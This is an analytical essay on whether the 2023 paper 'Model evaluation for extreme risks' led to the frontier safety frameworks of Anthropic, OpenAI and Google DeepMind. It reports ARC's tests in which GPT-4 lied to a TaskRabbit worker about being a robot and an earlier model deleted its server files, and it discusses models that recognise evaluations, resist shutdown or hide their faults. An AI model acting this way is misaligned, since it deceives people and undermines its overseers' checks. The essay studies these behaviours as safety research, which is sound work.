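# The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and the later convergence of AI developers' safety frameworks

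## The question, the documents and the evidence that could answer it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a model has that ability. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each published their first framework between September 2023 and May 2024. The three documents differ in name and in many details, but in each the company lists a few abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them periodically, and ties stronger protections to the results.

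*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 24 May 2023, four months before the earliest of these frameworks, with employees of all three companies among its authors. It urged developers to write internal policies for running such tests and responding to the results. The paper may have led to the frameworks, but the dates alone don't establish that. One of its authors, Paul Christiano, worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose evaluation team also advised Anthropic on its framework, so the same outsiders may have shaped both. The paper also reported that work on these tests was already under way, so it may have described what the companies already agreed on.

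The answer matters partly because safety frameworks have spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published frameworks and quotes a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers to write and publish one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most of this activity is still voluntary.

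### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The subject is frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models close to or beyond the most capable existing ones. During training, such models develop abilities that their developers did not plan and often did not foresee. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. A manufacturer would have to test each car to find out what it had built.

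A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm. ARC Evals, the evaluation team at ARC, ran one on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude before their wider release to find out whether the models could spread on their own, which would involve earning money, renting computers and running more copies of themselves. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown.

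A poor result on a capability test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to draw it out. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes prompting, fine-tuning and giving the model tools. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance.

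A test leads to action only if someone has decided beforehand which result calls for which response. That means setting a capability threshold, a stated level of ability, and specifying the safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. For example, under Anthropic (2023), one way a model can reach the "ASL-3" level is by substantially increasing the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. Anthropic committed to guarding the weights of such a model (the learned numbers that make it up, which anyone who steals them can run) well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to get them. It also committed not to release the model until expert testers had tried to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe. If its safeguards were not ready, it would pause training or delay release.

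Amodei called this an "if-then" structure. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) similarly describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of a model's dangerous capabilities. METR, formerly ARC Evals, announced its new name in December 2023 when the team left ARC to become an independent non-profit.

### The documents

Four documents carry most of the weight.

- 24 May 2023: *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues.
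- 19 September 2023, 118 days after the paper: version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 18 December 2023, 208 days after the paper: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).
- 17 May 2024, 359 days after the paper: version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from Google DeepMind (2024).

All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one revision in September 2025 and added another in April 2026. The first versions matter most for the question of origins, because by the time the companies wrote the later ones, each could read its competitors' frameworks and governments had begun to ask for such documents.

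### Three explanations

The first possibility is influence, meaning that the paper changed what developers did. Company staff who wrote or read it would have used its arguments internally and persuaded their managers to adopt a policy. If so, the frameworks would have come later or looked different without the paper.

The second explanation is that the paper and the frameworks had a common source, drawing on the same people and ideas. ARC is the obvious candidate. Amodei told the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that responsible scaling policies were "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center", and METR makes the same claim for itself. METR has a stake in that claim, but Amodei had less of one because he was crediting another organization. If this explanation is right, the frameworks would have turned out much the same without the paper, provided ARC's people had kept talking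 to the companies.

The remaining possibility is that the paper recorded an agreement the companies had already reached. This is easy to confuse with the common-source explanation, but the two differ in when the companies agreed. If the paper was a record, the companies had accepted by May 2023 that test results should govern what they train and release. If there was a common source, they could have been undecided in May and agreed one at a time, each after talking to the same advisers.

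Different explanations can also be true of different parts of the frameworks. For instance, the laboratories might have agreed on testing before the paper appeared, but committed to act on the results only because ARC pressed them to. So the question has to be asked separately about the frameworks' form (thresholds, safeguards and intervals between tests) and their methods (tests, scoring rules and elicitation procedures).

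Six checks can help to tell the explanations apart. The table gives the result that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Check | Influence | Common source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Company practice changes after May 2023 | Practice changes after contact with the shared advisers | The practice predates the paper |
| Citation or credit | Companies credit the paper | Companies credit the same third party | Companies credit their own earlier work, or nobody |
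| Shared wording | Phrases new in the paper recur in the frameworks | Phrases recur that come from the third party's texts | Phrases already occur in older company documents |
| Shared people | The paper's authors help to write the frameworks | The same outsiders advise on both | The authors already ran this work at their companies |
| Shared test procedure | Companies run tests that the paper sets out | Companies run one outside group's tests | Companies keep the tests they had |
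| Companies with no author on the paper | They act later, or match less closely | They match wherever the third party's ideas reached them | They have no prior agreement to act on |

### What the checks can and cannot show

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" came before all three frameworks, so it could have influenced them, but the order of publication doesn't show that it did. Publication dates can also mislead because they trail the work behind them. Anthropic wrote in its policy of 19 September 2023 that it had followed the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, but ARC Evals didn't publish its own account of that framework until 26 September. Someone with only those two dates would think ARC Evals had borrowed from Anthropic. The paper also trails earlier work, since it acknowledges the participants in a discussion of its topic held in February 2023. Amodei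 says that he spent 10 to 20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months. If those months ended at publication, he began around June, a few weeks after the paper appeared, which fits influence from the paper and conversations with ARC equally well. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence, since a practice that a company already had in 2022 cannot have come from a 2023 paper.

Corporate policies rarely cite research papers, so a citation would be strong evidence that the paper influenced a policy, while a missing citation is only weak evidence that it did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company whose staff relied on the paper would still leave it out of the policy 80% of the time, and that a company whose staff did not rely on it would leave it out 98% of the time. Finding no citation then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, which lowers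 a 50% probability to 45%. Finding a citation multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.02, or 10, which raises the same 50% to 91%. A missing citation means somewhat more in a document that credits other sources than in one with no credits. OpenAI recognised other organisations' responsible scaling policies, with a link to ARC Evals' post, and did not mention the paper. In a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind pointed to a UK government document, to METR, and to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, a company listing policies similar to its own has little reason to add a research paper, and credit is sometimes only a courtesy.

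Shared wording can be weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Shevlane and colleagues gave, as one measure of extreme risk, tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic defined a catastrophe by thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI used the same dollar figure but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals" instead of giving a number. The companies may have copied the dollar figure, but it is equally possible that anyone in this small circle would have chosen the same round number in 2023. Only an earlier text containing it could settle the question. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a common one, but it may only show continuity within a single company. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, announced the paper for Google DeepMind, and a year later the company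 named its framework's tests "early warning evaluations". This is fair evidence of continuity at Google DeepMind but has no bearing on OpenAI.

Several people are connected with more than one of the documents and could have carried ideas between them. Allan Dafoe, the last-named author of the 2023 paper, also co-wrote *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented Google DeepMind's framework to the public. Christiano is an author of the 2023 paper and one of the advisers Anthropic credits. This overlap makes coincidence unlikely, but it does little to distinguish the three explanations, because it would be expected under all of them. An employee's name on a paper also doesn't commit the employer to its contents. Learning what a person carried from one document to the other requires their own account, or a feature of the second document that they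 had already argued for in the first.

A shared test procedure would be the strongest evidence that the similarities between the frameworks are not a coincidence. Two companies could easily decide independently to test a model at intervals as it grows, but they are much less likely to choose the same tasks and pass mark independently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tied their tests to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, but they chose different intervals. OpenAI said it would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's threshold for self-replication is more specific: a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks, which it drew up in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. If another company had used the same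 list and pass mark, it would probably not have been by chance.

This check has two limits. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" describes the qualities of a good test and mentions a few tests in progress, but it contains no complete procedure that another laboratory could rerun. A shared procedure would therefore point towards a common source, but the lack of one would not count against the paper's influence on form. The paper also advises caution in sharing test datasets and elicitation techniques, since a bad actor could use both, so laboratories that followed the advice may have exchanged methods privately and left no public trace.

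Companies with no author on the paper are the nearest thing to a control group. They make up nine of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR examined: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other six belong to companies without an author on the paper, so a company did not need one to adopt capability thresholds.

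The nine companies with no author on the paper are a poor control group, however. Sixteen companies promised frameworks of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and any company that wrote one afterwards could consult three published examples. Anthropic also wanted companies to imitate one another, and Amodei spoke of a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas. Shevlane and colleagues thank Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, for comments, so at least one of the nine had some contact with the work. The companies whose staff co-wrote the paper were also probably the ones most worried about extreme risks, and they might have written frameworks early in any case. The most useful comparison is therefore with what the nine did between the paper's publication and the Seoul summit a year later.

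## The 2023 paper: its authors and its proposals

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" has 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for one of the three companies that went on to publish frameworks. Ten were at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe and the lead author, Toby Shevlane. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Christiano was the only author from ARC. Of the other seven, two came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one each from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal.

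The authors do not say whether they signed for their employers or for themselves, but their wording suggests they signed for themselves. The recommendations address "frontier AI developers" in general, and the paper contains no company commitments. It names particular companies mainly when reporting tests they had already run or begun.

Google DeepMind came closest to treating the paper as its own. On the company's website, Shevlane introduced it as "our latest paper", co-authored with colleagues from elsewhere. He added that "we" regard processes for tracking risky properties, and for responding to worrying results, as a critical part of responsible development. This is close to a statement of the company's opinion, although it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything. Research organisations also routinely post their staff's papers, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has its own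 page for this one.

The signatures are weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Two OpenAI employees and an Anthropic founder thought the proposals good enough to put their names to, and their employers presumably did not object, but we can infer little from this about what others at either company thought in May 2023.

Anthropic, with one author on the paper, published its framework first, followed by OpenAI, with two, and Google DeepMind, with ten. This order gives no support to the idea that the paper influenced companies in proportion to the number of authors at each. But three companies are too few to prove anything, one founder may have more influence than ten researchers, and a laboratory inside a company as large as Google may need longer to approve a policy.

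### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues were responding to a gap in testing: developers already checked models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the reciting of copyrighted text, but had very few tests for the ability to cause extreme harm. Their definition of extreme harm covered deaths, economic damage and severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of governments and publics. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

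The authors also wanted regulators to examine models themselves as well as their uses. The draft EU AI Act of the time singled out certain applications as "high-risk", but the authors argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in a setting that looks harmless.

The argument covers only misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The authors exclude harms that arise mainly from how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests on a model reveal little about them. They also exclude harms from models that do important jobs badly, which existing accuracy tests can detect.

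For dangerous capability evaluations, the paper contains a list of nine abilities to look for.

| Capability | Part of what it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding vulnerabilities in software and writing code that exploits them |
| Deception | Impersonating a human, or keeping track of what to withhold in order to maintain a lie |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical ones |
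| Political strategy | Planning how someone could gain and use political influence among several other actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Giving usable instructions for assembling a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to unexpected obstacles |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, including dangerous ones |
| Situational awareness | Telling whether it is in training, under test or in public use |
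| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its environment, earning money, and renting computers to run other AI systems |

Most of these are skills for exerting influence or threatening security, but situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned model evade human oversight. The authors call the list non-exhaustive. They left out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet, but grant that these could matter too.

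The list describes what a model "can" do, with an occasional "effectively" or "skilfully" to suggest a degree, but it sets no levels. Two days after the paper came out, Kahn (2023) wrote in *Fortune* (*Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*) that existing language models could basically already carry out cyberattacks and deceive people. A company that agreed with him would have had to decide for itself how much skill at cyberattacks was too much.

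### When to treat a model as dangerous

The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

Extreme harm requires that a model have the necessary capabilities and that either someone misuses it or it is misaligned. The rule treats the second condition as met, so the verdict depends on capabilities alone. This is cautious because a developer can't know in advance who will get hold of a model and has no reliable way to verify its aims. Under the rule, a model that has behaved perfectly in every test still counts as highly dangerous if it could show an amateur how to build a weapon.

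The model need not supply all of C itself. Shevlane explained that users could contribute some of the necessary skills, and that users or the model could get the rest by hiring other people or using other AI systems. So a model that can't handle laboratory equipment may still meet the condition if a trained biologist lacked only instructions. Testers who look only at what a model achieves alone will tend to underrate it.

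A developer could still release a model that capability tests class as "highly dangerous", but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Alignment evaluations are supposed to provide that assurance.

This relies heavily on the kind of test that Shevlane and colleagues expected to be hardest to build. They wanted testers to check whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, colludes with other AI systems against human interests, or gives in to malicious users. But a chatbot's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

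"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested several remedies. Testers could try many more situations, using AI systems to write the tests, or set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They could also study how behaviour in one setting carries over to another and examine a model's internal workings for signs of its goals. The paper described high confidence in a very capable model's alignment as an ambition. A developer in 2023 who applied the paper's rule strictly and found a model to be highly dangerous would have had no established way to qualify it for release.

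### From test results to decisions

The paper centres on a workflow that runs from before a model's training until after its release. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models, from earlier runs or from experiments leading up to the new one, to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. The forecast goes into a written training risk assessment.

During training, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause one in progress. It can then study why the problem arose, change the data, architecture or training tasks, or train a smaller model. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" warned against changes that improve a model's test scores without fixing the underlying problem.

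In a footnote, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers get used to the prospect of interruptions to training, have other useful work ready for the idle computers, and avoid firm promises to customers or investors to release a particular model on a particular date. A company that has promised a product for the spring will find it expensive to stop training in the winter, even if its policy requires it to.

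"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that the developer test the model again before release and let outsiders test it too. A deployment risk assessment then covers whether the model is safe to release and which guardrails it needs. An appendix lists nine things a developer could adjust in response to the results, including the number of users, the forbidden uses, the tools the model can access, how many actions it may take in a row, and whether customers can fine-tune it. The paper recommends releasing the model gradually and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. It suggests that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period.

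After release, the developer monitors the model, collects incident reports and designs new tests around any surprises. It also tests updates that could raise the risk, and a large update can require repeating the whole process. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests measuring the size of an update by the extra training, as a percentage of the original, or by the gain on benchmarks, but does not say what percentage would count as large. It also notes that a model may need testing before internal use, since a coding assistant for a company's own engineers could insert subtle weaknesses into their code.

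In the workflow, test results also inform transparency and security measures. Developers would report incidents to each other and to regulators, share their risk assessments before release, publish findings for other scientists, and give demonstrations to policymakers and company leaders. On security, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" counts the model itself as a possible attacker, alongside staff and outsiders. Its suggestions include isolating risky models on separate machines, monitoring their behaviour with the help of other AI systems, having systems ready to disable a model's actions quickly, and requiring two people to authorise any change to the infrastructure.

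Three groups would test the models. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access, so the authors saw no substitute for them. However, they suggested a safety team that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers would explore the model through an interface provided by the developer. Independent auditors would judge whether the developer should release the model or train a new one. Shevlane told Kahn that outside testing adds accountability and a check on companies' claims about their models.

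The paper gives outsiders little power. Its authors thought that the ecosystem of auditors was underdeveloped, and they reserved approval of training runs by an auditor or regulator for "mature governance regimes". Until those existed, a developer would decide alone. Shevlane and colleagues also wrote that risk assessments would "inform (or bind)" the important decisions, which leaves each company to choose whether a bad result obliges it to stop or add protections, or whether it can carry on.

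### Limitations, and the case against sharing too much

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists six limitations of such evaluations. Two weaken particular steps of the workflow. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so forecasts based on tests of small models may miss dangers in a larger one. A model with situational awareness could recognise an alignment evaluation and behave well because it is being tested. The other four limitations are more general. Testers can't foresee every way a model could cause extreme harm, a model may become more dangerous when it can use tools that don't exist yet, few outside auditors were available, and people may trust good results too much. Shevlane and colleagues concluded that such evaluations are necessary but not sufficient.

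They then described four hazards of the testing itself, the first two of which discourage developers from sharing their methods and results. Someone who wants a dangerous model can fine-tune one on the evaluators' datasets, and elicitation techniques that work on one model may work on a similar one. The authors asked for particular care with techniques that had required creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation, which are also the ones another laboratory would most like to have. Publishing a result can also cause harm by showing that something is possible, and they recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Deliberately training a dangerous model for research might need very high security, and they compared some of this work to gain-of-function research on viruses.

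Competition is the other hazard of sharing test results. Scores on dangerous capability tests tend to track a model's general ability, so a company that sees a rival's results before release learns something about the rival's next product. It may rush its own release in response, or conclude that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up.

To limit this, the authors sketched a possible rule for reporting between developers:

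- Developers report unexpected or important alignment problems to each other promptly. They describe the model's training only in outline, unless a certain class of methods is causing the problem and others need the details.
- They report when a model has passed certain dangerous capability thresholds, which can be set high to avoid giving away fine-grained information. Anything more waits until release.

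The rule fits awkwardly with the paper's advice on transparency. There the authors suggested that developers could share risk assessments before release with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public, and competitors can read whatever is public. But the rule does show that the authors expected companies to share warnings about alignment and the news that a model had crossed a threshold. They did not include test procedures. In this rule, a threshold marks the point at which a company tells its competitors something, whereas in the later frameworks a company that reaches a threshold must protect its own model.

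The third hazard is training to the test, in which developers train on the evaluations, accidentally or to pass an audit, and the scores stop measuring risk. The paper compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and recommended keeping some tests private. It also admitted that its own advice to avoid training models that fail could, over many years, favour training methods that produce models good at hiding their faults.

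The fourth is harm during the tests. When ARC tested GPT-4, it had the model write deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In an extreme case, a badly run test of self-proliferation could let the model actually spread.

### What a company would have had to add

At the end of the paper, the authors recommended that developers invest in research on these tests, "craft internal policies" for conducting and reporting them and responding appropriately to the results, support outside researchers, and educate policymakers. They also advised governments to track dangerous capabilities, fund outside evaluation, make external audits mandatory for highly capable models, and write the tests into the rules for releasing models.

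The second recommendation to developers is the nearest thing in the paper to a call for safety frameworks, and it takes up one sentence. The workflow gives it some content. But a manager who sat down in the summer of 2023 to write such a policy from this paper alone would soon have run out of instructions, for these reasons:

- There are no numerical thresholds. The figures for deaths and damage describe the scale of harm that the authors had in mind, and no test score corresponds to them.
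- There are no tiers. A model is highly dangerous or it isn't, and the suggested security measures don't become stricter by level.
- Tests during training happen "at regular intervals", with no indication of whether that means every week or every doubling of computing power.
- There is no test that another laboratory could run. Even Make-me-say, a manipulation game from Google DeepMind, gets only a one-sentence description. The authors wanted tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can watch a model approach a danger point, but they did not say where that point lies.

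The paper was meant as a blueprint, and it was written by people from a dozen organisations, who would probably have found it much harder to agree on a number than to agree that tests matter. The gaps limit how much of the later frameworks the paper can explain. A company could have taken from it the idea that tests should govern training and release, a list of abilities to test for, and an order of steps. Because the paper has no ladder of levels like Anthropic's or specific testing interval like OpenAI's, those features must have come from the companies themselves or from someone else.

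### The revised version and the paper's readers

Shevlane and colleagues posted a second version on 22 September 2023, three days after Anthropic published its policy. The new version differs from the May 2023 text only in corrected spelling and one added citation, to a 2022 paper on hazard analysis for models that write code. It does not mention Anthropic's policy, and the gaps remain. Anything the paper shares with the three frameworks was therefore in the paper first and can't have been borrowed from them.

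Reporters and commentators disagreed about whose paper it was. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* described it as a new paper from Google DeepMind. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, called it a framework presented by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in collaboration with universities and research centres, which treats the three companies as the authors and the other signatories as their helpers. Neither description fits the author list very well, and one signature from Anthropic is not enough to support The Decoder's claim that the company presented the framework.

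The newsletter also presented the proposals as firmer than they were. It said developers should deploy AI systems gradually "if and only if risk evaluations show that they’re safe". "Model evaluation for extreme risks" says that a good result is not enough to show safety and that a bad one may lead a developer to restrict a release instead of cancelling it. When Stein-Perlman (2023), in *DeepMind*, shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the only comment was a complaint that "model evals" was jargon that excludes outsiders.

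The Decoder found the proposals largely in line with calls the industry had already made, such as the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a US Senate hearing on AI. If that is right, the paper recorded opinions already in circulation, and the later frameworks may not have originated with it. But Altman was speaking to legislators about regulation, and a company can ask the government for rules without having decided to stop its own training runs.

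Kahn thought the paper was important because its ideas could form the basis of an industry-wide effort and guide regulators. But he was less interested in its specific proposals than in the leading laboratories' decision to write it together. OpenAI had withheld basic information about GPT-4, citing largely competitive reasons, and Google had said it would also be less open. Kahn thought the joint paper showed that companies were still willing to work on shared standards despite this. He doubted that such cooperation would stay easy without a government-sponsored process. Antitrust law was one obstacle, and that same week Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had called for legal protection for companies that discuss safety measures with each other.

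## What the laboratories shared before the paper appeared

If the paper only wrote down an existing agreement, the companies should have been acting on it before 24 May 2023, and there is a good deal of evidence that they were. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that work on tests for extreme risks was "already underway" and gave examples from all three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had let ARC Evals test models before their wider release, and OpenAI staff had helped to organise a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also reported near-unanimous support for such tests among 51 experts, about half of them from AI companies, in a survey that closed sixteen days before "Model evaluation for extreme risks" came out.

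This is strong evidence that people at the companies already believed in testing for dangerous abilities, and that at least OpenAI was doing it. There is much weaker evidence that any company had agreed to base its training or release decisions on the results.

### ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a conference talk about ARC Evals' work, Beth Barnes (2023) said her team's threshold was whether people could get a model, with fine-tuning if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The team chose this ability because many of the catastrophes they thought the next few generations of models could cause involved the model spreading across the internet at some stage. Barnes admitted that the test could miss some dangers, such as a model with narrow skill in biology that might help someone build a weapon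 but couldn't run a server.

A language model only produces text, so the testers wrote a short program that turned its text into actions on a cloud server. The model could run code, give a subtask to a new copy of itself, or write out its reasoning. The testers then gave it tasks that a model would have to manage to replicate itself. When the next step would have been illegal or taken a week, a person made up a plausible result. People also judged some of the outcomes and sometimes corrected the model's mistakes to see how much further it would get. Barnes conceded that this made the tests expensive and partly subjective, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a standard on them.

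Her example was text-davinci-003, one of the most capable public models at the time, which implies that she spoke before GPT-4's release in March 2023. The testers asked it to add a notice to its own program showing how much more text it could take in. It searched the right file, found no matches, and then summarized matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running on.

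OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a safety report on the model, that describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the server in use. ARC also tested whether GPT-4 could spread on its own if it started with a little money and an account with a language model provider. It found the model ineffective at this, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it.

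In one task that became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on ARC's full report, the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could lie to get a task done, but not that it could have worked out the whole plan alone.

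OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but neither the final version nor the ability to fine-tune the model. The final version could take in more text and solved some problems better, and limits in both areas had held back the earlier versions. Barnes's threshold also covered what a model could do after fine-tuning, so ARC could not fully apply its own standard. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement of the released model would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning. It released GPT-4 without waiting for either, so ARC's test result cannot have been a condition of release in the way the later frameworks require.

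OpenAI's account covers only GPT-4, but METR's records also include a test of Claude. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has a single entry for "GPT-4 and Claude", dated 17 March 2023 and marked as a partnership. The next entry is for GPT-4o, in August 2024. The gap of nearly 17 months suggests that outside testing was not yet routine for the companies in early 2023, although the list may leave out work that METR did not publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as piloting "informal" procedures, and says it did not yet have formal arrangements with them.

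OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore both accepted the same kind of test by March 2023, two months before the paper. But the test was ARC's, and the two companies were alike in letting ARC run it. This fits the common-source explanation at least as well as the idea that the paper recorded an agreement between laboratories.

Barnes's talk also contained several of the paper's other ideas. She wanted to test saved copies of a model at close intervals during training, and she worried that publicising dangerous abilities would encourage people to build them. She also said that current models did not refuse to try harmful things, and that her team felt safe about them only because they were not able to do those things. The paper's rule of thumb also judges a model by its abilities alone. Shevlane and colleagues thank Barnes for comments, so they had a direct route to her ideas besides having Christiano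 as a co-author.

### What OpenAI tested itself

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, nine months before the paper appeared, and began recruiting outside experts to probe it that same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk and law. OpenAI warned that its choice of experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

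OpenAI hired outside specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough for it to read at once, but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It was more useful for deception, and drafted realistic phishing emails when a tester gave it background about the target.

Testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about how someone might develop or obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. However, many of its answers were too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon, because materials and laboratory equipment are hard to get.

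Anthropic's ASL-3 level, published six months later, also uses search engines as its baseline. The 2023 paper contains no such baseline, so this feature of Anthropic's policy had a precedent at another company but not in the paper. The comparison is an obvious one, however, and Anthropic may have thought of it independently.

In the chemical test, a red teamer (an expert asked to attack or misuse a system to find its faults) connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking whether a supplier sold a compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found alternatives that were for sale. When the red teamer tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the red teamer as a university researcher or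 made a mistake with the package.

Most of the paper's nine dangerous capabilities had already had at least a rough test by the time the paper listed them.

| Capability in the 2023 paper | Earlier or ongoing test |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Security experts tested GPT-4 on finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Weapons acquisition | Experts compared GPT-4 with search engines |
| Self-proliferation | ARC tested GPT-4 and Claude |
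| Persuasion and manipulation | Red teamers used GPT-4 to write propaganda; Google DeepMind was developing Make-me-say |
| Long-horizon planning | ARC asked GPT-4 for sensible high-level plans |
| Situational awareness | ARC asked GPT-4 to identify weak points in its own situation |
| Deception | Only in passing, in the TaskRabbit task |
| Political strategy | None in the GPT-4 system card |
| AI development | None in the GPT-4 system card |

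The record explanation therefore accounts for the paper's list of capabilities better than for its other parts. The tests were uneven, however. ARC's work on planning and situational awareness consisted of single items in a longer list of tasks, and most tests used one company's model. OpenAI published no result that would have made it hold GPT-4 back. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use.

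### Two meetings in February 2023

Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in the online discussion of their topic and those in a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised the workshop.

Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and left in November 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*. He had led his team's evaluations for dangerous capabilities, according to *Steven Adler*, a profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety training programme. Leung, whom the paper lists under OpenAI, was probably there in February too. The acknowledgements do not identify le Roux's employer or list who attended either event.

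Three months before the paper came out, people at OpenAI thought these tests important enough to spend a day on, and one of the workshop's organisers later co-wrote the paper. The paper was evidently drawing on work inside at least one company, as well as advising it. It is unknown whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind sent anyone to the workshop. If staff from all three attended, that would be some of the best evidence that the laboratories reached a common view by talking to each other. An attendance list would show who was there, but minutes would be better evidence because people can attend a workshop without agreeing.

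### The May 2023 survey

The survey is the only attempt to measure agreement directly. Schuett and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts on the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55.4%) replied. Of these, 25 (49%) were from AI companies, a category that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

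Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that these companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities received a mean rating of 1.9. The published agreement rate was 98%, or 50 of the 51 respondents, and nobody disagreed.

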